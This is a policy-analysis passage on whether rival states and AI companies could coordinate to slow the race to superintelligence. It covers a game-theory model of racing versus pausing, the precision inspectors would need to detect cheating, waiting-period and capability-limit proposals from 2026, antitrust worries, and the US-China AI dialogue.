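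There are reasons both to expect a preventive war and to doubt that one would happen. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to its country's sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

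A rival might also attack because it feared that nobody would control the new AI. Loss of control is the third danger in Rendall and colleagues' "triple risk", after being overtaken and starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would have reason to worry about it losing control of its AI. If a state skipped safety checks to move faster, others might therefore sabotage its project for fear that it would succeed and dominate them, or that it would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

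Rivals would find it very difficult to judge when to attack the leader. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained highly capable AI. But early on, rivals have the least evidence that the lead will ever become decisive. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertain period is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could make the world safer by shortening it. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but states that fear sabotage have a strong reason to hide what they are doing.

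## How competitors could slow down together

Two rivals may both want to slow down for selfish reasons if they fear a disaster more than they fear losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when this would be true of two states trying to build superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

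### When both states would rather pause

In the model, each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes full precautions (a safety level of 1), so its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If Δ/σ is 0.2, the leader wins about 55% of the time, and if Δ/σ is 2, it wins about 88% of the time. Racing while the other state pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability.

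If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. C can be much greater than 1 in this model, because extinction would be worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster was never worse than a bitter enemy's success.

Suppose W is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and σ is 0.1. The paper's formulas then give these results.

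| Outcome | Leader has a 55% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | C from 1.8 to 7.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 7.9 | C above 3.6 |

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, racing while the follower pauses would raise that only to 97%. The follower could raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it would have to fear disaster much more than the leader does before it would join a pause.

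A pause becomes easier if losing is less painful or the technology is less certain. In the close race, the follower is willing to join a pause once C reaches 1.8. That threshold would fall to about 1.0 if the loser still got 30% of the prize, and to about 0.8 if instead σ doubled to 0.2 and the lead stayed the same.

However, the word "pause" is misleading, because it describes something closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. Two states that both pause still finish the race, and one of them wins with a perfectly safe superintelligence. Assuming perfect safety makes pausing look better than it would if full precautions left some risk. The 15% figure for racing is also a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

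Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But public worry does not show how much a government would give up to avoid a disaster. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

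### If neither side can see the other pause

Suppose the race is close and C is 3. The table shows what each state can expect.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Leader 0.55, follower 0.45 | Leader −0.14, follower 0.31 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 0.34, follower −0.23 | Leader 0.02, follower −0.07 |

Each state does best if both pause and worst if it pauses alone. The leader should pause only if it is at least 43% sure that the follower will, and the follower only if it is at least 54% sure that the leader will. If C were 2, the follower would have to be 91% sure. Being able to check on a rival therefore matters most when states are only moderately afraid of a disaster. In a close race, a lack of verification can determine whether pausing is in a state's interest, though Roussel and colleagues treat it as a separate practical problem.

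The model also leaves out small violations, because a state can choose only a safety level of 0.85 or 1. With C at 3, the follower would not break the pause by racing openly. But if it could secretly lower its safety level to 0.99, its chance of winning would rise from 45% to 47.5%, at a 1% risk of disaster if it won, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.450 to 0.456. The leader would also gain from this cut, though by less. C would have to be above about 4.2 for neither state to be tempted. The first small cut is the most tempting because further cuts bring less speed for the same added risk. A pause can therefore weaken through cheating that is hard to detect, even when neither state would openly break it.

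### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for help in slowing down. Their statement called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement was not binding and set no limit, which probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign.

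After the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, proposing that an agency like the one that regulates American aviation oversee technical testing of the most advanced models. The essay of 12 September went further, with a plan in three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. The plan immediately bound only Anthropic, and only to the first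 step. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models give researchers far more to study than those of 2023 did.

The essay of 30 November proposed a federal law instead of voluntary promises. Companies would have to assess risks and accept embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test their models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one, according to UA.News. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

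The speed limit is a waiting period after each new frontier model, during which its developer may not use it to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

A wait sets a developer back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets them back 18 days of work at the old pace, and a 14-day wait sets them back less than three. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level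 of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one. Anthropic describes its waiting period as an experiment and a small first step, so the criticism applies more to the promise than to the proposed law.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had said that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which would limit the speed of progress, their proposal would limit the level of capability. A developer could approach the limit as fast as it liked, but would then have to stop until the limit was raised. OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards, so it does not yet bind anyone,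 including OpenAI.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing, since it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also let the government place its own evaluators inside companies. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept up the pace METR estimated for it, the company would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its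 old rate.

### What inspectors would have to detect

An agreement to slow down can fail even if inspectors catch every large violation. Suppose it lasts for T weeks, and inspectors cannot detect a developer that moves faster than the agreement allows by a fraction m or less. A careful cheater can then build a time lead of m × T weeks. If a lead of L weeks would be enough to give it a decisive advantage, or to make its rivals abandon the agreement, then the agreement is secure only if

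m × T < L, so m < L/T.

If L is four weeks and the agreement lasts two years, inspectors must be able to detect any speed advantage above 3.8%. Developer A's 5% advantage would give it a lead of just over five weeks. If being ahead also made A faster, inspectors would have to detect even smaller advantages.

Large violations are easier to see, but inspectors have less time to find them. A developer that secretly worked at twice the permitted speed would gain a four-week lead in four weeks. At five times the permitted speed, it would gain the same lead in one week.

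Inspectors cannot catch a 5% violation by measuring progress. METR could not measure Anthropic's speed nearly that precisely, even with the company's internal data. Inspectors can use shared capability measures to tell whether a developer has crossed an agreed limit, but these measures are far too imprecise to tell whether it got there two weeks early by skipping a review.

Embedded evaluators could check the review itself and see whether researchers used a new model during its waiting period. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would work less well between hostile states, because an inspector who knows a laboratory well enough to find a skipped review may also learn methods to copy and weaknesses to attack. A state could also run a second project that inspectors never visit.

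Chip monitoring could help find a hidden project, because a large data centre needs a lot of equipment and electricity. It is less useful for detecting a small diversion inside a known data centre. A company that secretly diverted 5% of its 500,000 chips could use those 25,000 chips to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Even perfect records would not reveal a better algorithm or a missing safety review.

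IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. Preparing before an agreement begins makes sense because a cheater could gain several weeks while inspectors were still developing and testing their methods.

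Once inspectors find a small violation, someone has to punish it. In the example with C at 3, the follower gains only 0.006 by lowering its safety level to 0.99, so a 10% chance of a penalty worth 0.06 would remove the temptation. But if the only penalty is to end the agreement, the leader may prefer to ignore the violation, because it loses about 0.04 from the follower's cheating and would lose 0.53 from a return to open racing. A workable agreement needs milder penalties, such as a fine or a longer waiting period for the offender.

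### Would an American slowdown help China?

The most common objection is that China would catch up. Roussel and colleagues report that after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, AEI argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". AEI pointed out that Alibaba's head had soon afterwards announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

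The larger the slowdown, the more serious the objection. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies carried on as before, the United States would lose six months, possibly its entire lead. If American companies slowed down by a tenth over the same year, the loss would be about five weeks.

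These figures leave out any slowdown in Chinese progress. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and if they caught up, they would have to find new methods themselves. A modest American slowdown would therefore probably shrink the lead by less than the figures imply, though nobody knows how much less.

Amodei proposes slowing down while keeping export controls on chips, so that the United States can give up some time without losing its lead in computing power. This may be a good plan for American companies, but it makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China would have to agree to slow down while it is behind and has fewer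 chips, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the follower is already harder to persuade than the leader.

### Cartels, incumbents and stored-up progress

Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together would attract antitrust investigations. It also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to start helping it. If OpenAI kept that promise, two of the strongest competitors would become one, which competition authorities might well oppose even if it made an accident less likely.

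Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination they would allow, and Amodei accepts that some kinds would need government support. A waiting period set by law largely avoids the question of what coordination is allowed, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. Large companies could still lobby over what the rule says.

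Today's leaders might also benefit from the rules, since a uniform slowdown would keep them in front and give them longer to earn money from their best models. But a waiting period could have the opposite effect if, like Anthropic's, it covers only models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait after each advance, while a follower whose new model matched the leader's could use it for research immediately. The leader would be unlikely to stay satisfied with a rule that slowed only itself.

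A slowdown could also end in a sudden jump. Suppose developers stopped training new models for a year but continued their research, and algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold in the meantime. When the halt ended, they could use the whole gain, along with any new chips they had bought, to train their next models. Society would have had an extra year to prepare but would then face a year's progress all at once.

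Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit gradually. For example, they could allow each new model at most 1.5 times the effective compute of the previous one, where effective compute means training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Developers would need five models to use a sixfold gain, which would take about ten months with a 60-day wait after each. A regulator would have to measure algorithmic efficiency accurately, which would be difficult because companies treat their algorithms as commercial secrets. Amodei's proposal to slow progress without stopping it would also leave less progress stored up, but it would give safety researchers less time.

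### What companies and governments have agreed

The leading American companies have agreed to more inspection, but not to a common pace of development. Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September plan. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

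The accord has four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and try to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both comply while one had a much stricter auditor. The accord is also mostly about safeguards, so a company can comply with it without slowing down.

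A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and on a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could prevent a disaster in which a state mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate attack. But the two governments have not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, and the channel would not let either check whether the other was keeping to such a limit.

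Trump cited the American lead, which he put at a year or more, as a reason not to cooperate. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, in remarks quoted by CBS News. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a large lead is in the best position to pause. It races only if it has little fear of losing control of its AI, or if it expects the follower to race and does not fear a disaster enough to pause alone.
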